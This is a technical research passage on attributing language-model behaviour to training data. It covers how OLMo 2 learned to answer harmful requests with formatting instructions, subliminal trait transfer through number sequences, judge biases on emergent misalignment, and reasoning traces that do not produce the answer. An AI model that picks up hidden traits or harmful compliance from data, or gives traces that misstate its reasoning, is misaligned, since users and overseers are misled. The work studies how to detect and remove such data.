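Researchers put the harm in the datasets above. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) instead uses the real preference data for OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The data contains 378,341 pairs of answers. Each pair answers one prompt, and training teaches the model to prefer the accepted answer to the rejected one.

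One study looked for changes in behaviour without choosing a behaviour in advance. For a sample of user prompts, it computed the difference between the average activations for the model's answers before and after preference training. For each training pair, it subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the accepted answer's. Clustering the cosine similarities between the two kinds of vector revealed several changes, including bold titles and longer replies to greetings. One cluster contained harmful requests that the model had refused before preference training but answered afterwards.

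On 120 prompts where a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words", followed a harmful request, the model complied about 7.6% of the time. It almost never complied without the instruction. In the cluster's training pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

To trace the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 harmful prompts and sampled 100 answers to each, with and without a formatting instruction. They kept the 150 prompts where only the combination of preference training and instruction led to harmful answers. They used the average direction over these prompts as their measurement and ranked the training pairs by cosine similarity to it. The next table shows the rate of harmful answers after they removed the top-ranked pairs and repeated the preference training. LESS is the gradient-based method described earlier,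 and the toxicity judge is a language model that rated both answers in every pair.

| Pairs removed | Random | LESS | Average direction | Toxicity judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| 12,000 | 8.2% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| 30,000 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 2.9% | 3.6% |

The best result is a fall of 63%, and scores on mathematics and instruction following did not change. Rates in the random column differ by up to 1.5 points for reasons unrelated to the behaviour, so the column is a useful guide to noise. By that standard, the average direction's lead over LESS at 30,000 pairs is probably real, but its lead over the toxicity judge may be noise.

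Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the top 30,000 pairs lowered the rate by 78%, to 1.7%. Swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered it, to 5.0%, so part of the drop did not depend on the ranking. Mathematics scores fell from 72.5% to about 68% after the swap.

Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the direction, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. These figures leave out the work of finding and checking the 150 prompts.

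Xiao and Aranguri also compared the average with an alternative that scores each training pair by its highest similarity to any of the 150 single-prompt directions. Removing 30,000 pairs chosen with the alternative left the harmful rate at 4.5%, compared with 2.9% for the average. But the alternative was better at finding bad sources. The answers came from 20 language models, and removing all pairs from the four models most over-represented near the top of each ranking left the rate at 1.2% with the alternative and 2.3% with the average. Averaging suits a behaviour with one main cause, but it can hide rarer causes when different prompts trigger the behaviour for different reasons.

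### A preference carried by numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. For example, a teacher model that prefers dogs writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on them starts to name dogs as its favourite animal. No judge could find the responsible examples by reading them, so attribution ought to be especially valuable.

In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three models with three animals each. Their φ was based on the loss on answers that name the animal, over many prompts about favourite animals. They ranked the training data using the cosine similarity of gradients, a contrastive version that subtracts the average score for 16 other animals, and EK-FAC. To check the rankings, they trained one student on the top tenth of the data and another on the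 bottom tenth. They divided the difference in how often these students named the animal by the same difference between a fully fine-tuned student and the base model. A value of 1 means that the two differences are equal.

EK-FAC scored between 0.25 and 1.30 in every setting when it ranked single tokens and the researchers masked the rest from the loss. When it ranked whole sequences, its score was indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine settings. For Qwen2.5-3B, filtering worked well for dogs and much less well for elephants. The two methods based on cosine similarity had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings, and subtracting the other animals did not fix this. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for the failures.

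Masking tokens plausibly works better than sorting whole sequences because the signal is thinly spread. Earlier work found that only the tokens on which teachers with different preferences disagree carry the trait, and these make up about 10% of the data. If those tokens are randomly distributed, 88% of 20-token sequences contain at least one. Sorting whole sequences then does little to separate the data, while masking tokens can remove the signal and keep the rest. Masking the disagreeing tokens worked better than EK-FAC in most settings, but finding them requires several teachers with different preferences, which nobody would have for an unknown trait.

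The text inside φ mattered here too. One version used an artificial one-word answer, the animal's name, and the other used the biased model's own longer replies. For single tokens, the one-word version gave the stronger signal. Nautiyal found the reverse for the planted nonsense word, where the model's own answers worked better than the word placed at the start of a reply. A longer reply adds realistic context but also many tokens unrelated to the animal.

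### Removing examples or rewriting them

A disposition can also be measured without a judge or a direction. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied abstention, the tendency to decline a question that has no reliable answer. Their φ was the average log-probability per token of suitable refusals to 300 such questions. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, then changed the top or bottom 2.5% and retrained with the data in the same order. The outcome was how often the model declined questions that were not part of φ.

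Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and none of the other weights tested gave a consistent pattern. But keeping the questions and replacing the answers with refusals made the model decline more often, and replacing the answers with attempts to respond made it decline less often. Both effects were clearly larger than those from rewriting random examples. The results for refusing unsafe requests were similar.

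The influence formula for replacing an answer gives one reason why rewriting is stronger. If the original answer scores −2 on φ and a refusal would score 3, the predicted effect is 5 for rewriting and 2 for deletion. The formula also predicts that rewriting an example that already contains a refusal will have little effect, unless the new refusal scores much higher than the old one. Luo and colleagues nevertheless found that rewriting the highest-scoring examples often had a large effect early in training, but that the effect then faded.

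The ranking may therefore be finding questions that matter for abstention, whether their current answers push the model toward abstaining or away from it. The top examples include a refusal to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland. The bottom ones include a question asking whether the model knows two pieces of music, followed by a confident answer. Both concern what a model can know. If this reading is right, the scores are useful for choosing where to intervene but predict the effects of deletion poorly. The poor predictions could come from the approximations in the influence formula or from the gap between the log-probability of a few hundred refusals and the model's actual rate of abstaining, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

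### The trait or a correlate of it

A judge or a direction may respond to something that usually accompanies the trait instead of the trait itself. Suppose a judge meant to score the safety of advice marks down blunt, overconfident answers. Examples that teach bluntness will rank high, removing them will improve the judge's scores, and the experiment will seem to succeed even if the model's advice is no safer. Paulo and colleagues used the same judge for φ and for the test after retraining, so their results can't rule this out.

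When the model was trained on the least influential 20% of the data, its rate of bad answers on the training topic fell from about 95% to just under 80%. So the influential examples may partly be those that teach the narrow task best, and general misalignment may follow from how well the model learned that task.

Agreement between model judges is weak evidence that they are accurate, because language models may share the same biases. Paulo and colleagues' judge had a correlation of about 0.9 with another model, while Li and colleagues' judge had a correlation of only 0.6 with people on 200 answers. The judges and the answers differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but at a correlation of 0.6, much of the variation in a judge's scores could reflect something other than what people were rating. Scoring the retrained models with human graders, or with a judge not used in φ, would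 be a stronger check.

The evidence for directions is mixed. *Concept Influence* used activations as φ and a text judge as the test, so the direction at least tracked something the judge could detect in the answers. But a trait may not have a single direction. Li and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned versions of the same model. The cosine similarity between the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice was 0.77, but between those from bad medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04.

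They also found that fine-tuned models behave differently from models prompted to be evil. After fine-tuning on insecure code, harmful answers became rarer with distance from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75 over four models. With an evil system prompt, the average correlation was −0.08. A direction extracted with such prompts may therefore describe the prompted role better than it describes the change caused by the training data.

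A useful test before running attribution is to add the direction to the activations of a model without the trait. When Xiao and Aranguri did this to the version of OLMo 2 from before preference training, compliance rose from 0% to 29% on harmful requests with a formatting instruction but barely changed on those without one. The direction therefore represented that particular behaviour and not harmfulness in general.

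The test has to use the model and data being studied. When Li and colleagues removed the medical direction from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, its misalignment rate fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

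## Reasoning traces and final answers

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give an answer. To find out why such a model answered 21, one can attribute the steps, the number 21, or both. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), which studies how models learn from such traces, writes the log-probability of the whole text as a sum:

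log p(trace, answer | question) = log p(trace | question) + log p(answer | trace, question)

A training document's score on the whole text is therefore its score on the trace plus its score on the answer.

### A long trace and a short answer

Suppose the trace has 300 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, and the answer is one token with a probability of 0.99. The trace's log-probability is −31.6 and the answer's is −0.01. The gradient weights each token by 1 − p, so the 300 trace tokens have a combined weight of 30 and the answer token has a weight of 0.01. Attribution scores for the whole text therefore reflect the trace almost entirely.

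Using only log p(answer | trace, question) as φ leaves out the log-probability of the trace itself, but the result may be less informative than the user hoped. Once a model has written "3 × 7 = 21" in its trace, it only has to copy the 21. The top documents will be texts that end a calculation by restating its result, and they need not teach any multiplication.

The start of the answer can also be unclear. As *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out, the text after the trace can be long and often summarises the reasoning. To measure the answer alone, the user has to limit φ to the tokens that state the result.

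### The answer by any route

A model can reach the same answer through many different traces. Its total probability of giving answer a to question q is a sum over all traces z:

p(a | q) = Σ p(z | q) p(a | z, q)

The gradient has the same form as the one for a set of phrasings:

∇log p(a | q) = Σ p(z | a, q) [∇log p(z | q) + ∇log p(a | z, q)]

The weight p(z | a, q) is the share of the answer's probability that comes through trace z. As with phrasings, averaging the gradients of sampled responses that end in the answer gives an estimate. For a single question, the ranking is the same as when the measurement is the average correctness of sampled solutions, which Zhu and colleagues used to choose practice problems.

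For example, suppose a model calculates 16 × 25 in one of three ways. Half of the time, it splits 16 into 10 and 6, then answers 400 with probability 0.99. It takes a quarter of 1,600 30% of the time, then answers 400 with probability 0.9. The remaining 20% of the time, it rounds the numbers, then answers 400 with probability 0.1. Overall, it answers 400 with probability 0.785. Splitting contributes 63% of that probability, quartering 34% and rounding 3%.

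Document E makes the model split more often and quarter less often. Document F raises the log-odds of "400" by 1 after the model splits or quarters. Document G makes the model round less often and use the other two methods more. The user has seen a response that used splitting.

| Document | Change in log p of splitting, quartering, rounding | Score on the whole response | Score on the answer given the trace | Score on the answer by any route |
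|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.3, −0.5, 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.02 |
| F | 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| G | 0.25, 0.25, −1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.22 |

A different document ranks first in each column. E is the best answer if we ask where the model learned this method, F if we ask where the last step came from, and G if we ask what makes the model reach 400 by any route. A developer who wants more correct answers should look for documents like G.

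As with a set of phrasings, the gradient goes to zero if the model always reaches the answer. The log-odds of p(a | q) avoid this as long as some samples fail, and their gradient is the average gradient over the successful responses minus the average gradient over the failed ones.

### Documents behind simple mathematics

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked whether models retrieve solutions they have seen or apply a general method. They gave two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 reasoning questions each and 40 factual ones, such as which mountain is the tallest. The reasoning questions came from tasks that the model got right at least 80% of the time: two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope between two points for both.

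Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC to score a sample of five million pretraining documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens. Their φ was the log-probability of the model's full response, including the trace. They divided each score by the response's information content, which is its negative log-probability in nats.

In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document's influence on one question was a good predictor of its influence on another question of the same task with different numbers. The correlation was strongest for slopes in the larger model. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. The p-values, all below 4 × 10⁻⁸, are not very informative, because with five million documents a correlation of 0.0025 would reach that level. Better evidence comes from a control in which questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly had uncorrelated scores.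 However, some of the correlation seemed to come from the way the model formatted its steps.

Individual documents usually had less influence per nat on reasoning responses than on factual ones, particularly in the larger model. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models draw on a more general set of documents when they reason. However, the comparison also depends on how predictable each kind of response is. If a document raises a token's log-odds by 1, its influence per nat is 0.95 when the token has a probability of 0.9 but only 0.39 when the probability is 0.1.

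They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer to each question. For reasoning questions, they also counted cases where separate documents together contained all the steps.

| Questions whose answer was in the top 500 documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample included documents that contained a step's answer but ranked outside the top 500, so those steps were in the training data but the model did not rely on them much. The evidence is weaker for slopes and equations, where the search found only three such steps, so many of the answers may not have been in the sample.

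The top documents often showed how to do the calculation. Code or a formula for the slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with much programming content, were about ten times as common near the top as in the training data. They were also over-represented near the bottom, among the documents that made the responses less likely.

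These results depend on including the trace in φ. In one arithmetic response, the model writes "3 * 7 = 21" and then says that the answer is 21, so the final number adds almost nothing to φ. The ranking therefore reflects how the model writes out a solution, and might differ for a model that answers without steps. Ruis and colleagues also left out the fine-tuning data. They searched only a sample of documents, and acknowledge that the models might rely on rare documents missing from it, though they consider this unlikely.

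### Mathematics and code in fine-tuning data

Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, applied the same kind of influence function to fine-tuning. They used the average log-likelihood of 100 correctly answered problems as φ, a smooth substitute for accuracy. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 17,000 problems with traces written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

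Difficult mathematics and programming problems had the most influence on mathematics, and easy programming problems had the most influence on programming. Code data also had a substantial influence on mathematics, which fits what Ruis and colleagues found in pretraining. Kou and colleagues then replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard programming problems with easy ones, and fine-tuned the model again. They also tried the reverse. The table shows accuracy in percent on two years of AIME, a competition for high school students, and on two larger benchmarks.

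| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0 | 6.7 | 77.2 | 33.8 |
| Harder mathematics, easier code | 20.0 | 16.7 | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| Easier mathematics, harder code | 13.0 | 10.0 | 76.4 | 30.0 |

AIME has only 30 problems a year, and the doubled score on AIME 2024 is a gain of three. The opposite replacement also beat the original data on both AIME tests. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the recommended mix left the MATH500 score unchanged and raised the programming score by only 0.2 points. The clearest support for the influence scores is that programming accuracy fell from 33.8% to 30.0% when the data contained harder code.

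Kou and colleagues also broke influence down by training token. For mathematics, the most influential tokens were often connecting words such as "Wait" and "However", while for code they were mostly syntax. They interpret this as a difference between two kinds of reasoning, but shared wording could also explain it. If the text scored by φ includes traces that use "Wait" often, then training on "Wait" makes that text more likely whether or not it makes the model better at mathematics.

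### When several steps are needed

Adding up the scores of individual documents assumes that each document contributes the same amount regardless of what else is in the data. This can fail for multi-step problems, because a document that teaches one step is useless if nothing teaches the other steps, and redundant if another document teaches the same step.

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) built a task with both effects in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*. The model starts from a number and applies three additions in a row, such as 2 → 6 → 13 → 16, wrapping around after 30. Each addition has a special token, whose meaning the model has to learn. In the largest version, each chain uses two additions that the model can learn only from particular groups of training data, with three interchangeable groups for each addition and 24 groups in all. The researchers trained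 a small model from scratch on each of many random subsets of the groups.

Heidari and colleagues let each trained model write its own intermediate numbers, always taking the most likely one, and then measured the log-probability of the correct final number. This measurement depends on every step, because a wrong intermediate number usually makes the correct final number very unlikely. A gradient computed with one correct trace held fixed would capture only the effect on the last step. Heidari and colleagues could use this φ because their method, like other datamodels, needs only the value of φ, not its gradient.

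Their method replaces the fixed contributions of a linear datamodel with a sum of R products:

φ ≈ Σᵣ Πⱼ (αᵣⱼ + βᵣⱼ zⱼ)

Here zⱼ is 1 if group j is in the training data and 0 if it isn't, and α and β are fitted numbers. Multiplying the factors lets one group's effect depend on all the others without a separate coefficient for every combination. This is the CP version of the method. The TT version, used in the last row of the table, arranges the factors in a chain.

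The first two columns give the prediction error on unseen subsets, where 1 is the error from always predicting the average. The last column gives the error, in nats, in predicting the effect of removing all three groups that teach the same addition.

| Method | Error after 512 training runs | Error after 1,024 training runs | Error on joint removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear datamodel | 0.69 | 0.67 | 2.74 |
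| Regression with up to three-way interactions | 0.51 | 0.34 | 3.87 |
| Products (CP) | 0.15 | 0.09 | 1.94 |
| Products in a chain (TT) | 0.19 | 0.07 | 1.40 |

Doubling the number of runs barely helps the linear datamodel, so its problem is the assumption of fixed contributions, not a lack of data. Heidari and colleagues designed the task to have strong interactions, and the new method's advantage was smaller in ordinary fine-tuning. When Qwen2-7B was fine-tuned on facts about sport and music, the new method raised the share of variance explained from 0.58 to 0.67. Better predictions didn't always lead to better data selection. In a 12-group version of the task, regression with three-way interactions was as good as the new method at selecting useful sets of groups.

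The 12-group version also shows how leave-one-out scores can fail. Two groups teach each addition, so removing any single group changes nothing. Every group's exact leave-one-out score is therefore zero, yet the model can't solve the task if both groups for one addition are missing.

### Arithmetic learned during pretraining

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn arithmetic by training models with 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch on equal parts web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, single facts such as "88 × 2 = 176", descriptions in words, and code with the results in comments. The training data included problems that required multiplying and then adding, but none that required adding and then multiplying. The test consisted of 200 add-then-multiply problems.

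The measurement function φ was the loss on the output tokens for held-out problems. The output lists each intermediate result and then repeats the last one as the final answer, so φ mostly measures loss on the trace. Because the loss is continuous, it was useful early in training, when the larger model still got all 200 problems wrong and there was no variation in accuracy to attribute.

MAGIC overflowed when computing scores over the whole training run of the 86-million-parameter model, leaving 45% of them unusable. Limiting the size of the gradients fixed the overflow, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22. In the larger model, MAGIC's LDS was 0.86 to 0.99 over 100-step windows. In the smaller model, its LDS was −0.08 over a 400-step window, although that test also used smaller batches.

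Even accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues trained on the same 512-token blocks with another seed, batch size or optimiser, the new scores had a rank correlation of at most 0.09 with the original ones, and the overlap between the top 5% of blocks was close to chance. The EK-FAC scores of Paulo and colleagues agreed far better between seeds, plausibly because, unlike MAGIC scores, they don't depend on an example's exact place in the training order.

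The pattern across formats did carry over between runs. Worked examples and single facts appeared among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks at 2.1 to 2.6 times their share of the data. To test what the model needed, the researchers removed an equal number of blocks of one format at a time and continued training with three different seeds. The model solved 148 of the 200 problems with random blocks removed, 144 without the descriptions in words, 139 without the code, 126 without the single facts and none without the worked examples.

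The last result may reflect format more than arithmetic, because only the worked examples shared the test's format. Arithmetic-trained models solved up to 99% of problems written in a familiar form and at most 2% of the same problems written in ordinary English. Descriptions in words and code could not replace worked examples, even though they show the same calculations. At this scale, the models did not transfer a procedure between formats as freely as the findings of Ruis and colleagues might suggest. However, an 86-million-parameter model trained first on code solved 130 problems after a short phase of arithmetic, compared with 26 for one trained first on web text, which supports the idea that code prepares a model for mathematics.

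### When the trace did not produce the answer

A trace reads like an explanation of the answer, but the model may have reached the answer some other way. Training can encourage this. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) notes that the training of R1-Zero, another DeepSeek model, rewarded correct solutions regardless of the content of the traces. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) therefore distinguishes whether the answer is correct from whether the trace is a valid derivation of it.

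To test how much the trace matters, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut each trace off after every sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. In most traces, confidence in the final answer rose sharply at a single sentence and then stayed high. On average, this happened near the middle of the trace. Gemma 4 26B often reached this point after 13% to 23% of the tokens, while gpt-oss-20b took 43% to 68%.

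Scalena and colleagues also changed a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems. When they changed numbers after the point where the answer had settled, the model kept its answer in 95% of cases. When they changed numbers before that point and cut off the rest of the trace, it kept its answer in 61%. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the model could still read an intact version of its earlier reasoning only in the first case. They left out problems that the model could solve without a reasoning trace, so the results cover only cases where reasoning helped.

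If φ is the log-probability of the whole trace, then for a model like Gemma most of the tokens may come after the answer has settled. The top documents could be ones that led the model to write "Wait, let me check" and have little to do with how it found the answer. φ can be limited to the tokens before the answer settles, but this requires finding that point in every trace.

Text that has no effect on one answer can still be useful as training data. When Kou and colleagues removed passages from the training data in which the model looks for another approach after reaching the correct answer, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 77.2% to 73.8%. These passages may teach a model to try another approach, which helps when its first answer is wrong.

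The any-route measurement partly solves the problem by itself. If the model in the earlier example answered 400 with the same probability whichever method it wrote down, the weights p(z | a, q) would equal the model's ordinary probabilities for the traces, and the gradients of log p(z | q) would average to zero. Documents E and G, which only change the choice of method, would then score zero, and only documents that affect the answer directly would get credit.

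A zero can also mean that the model always writes the same essential step. If every trace contains the step, there are no traces without it to compare with, and the documents the model learned it from get no credit either. Deleting or changing the step and checking whether the answer changes can distinguish these cases, but sampling more traces can't.
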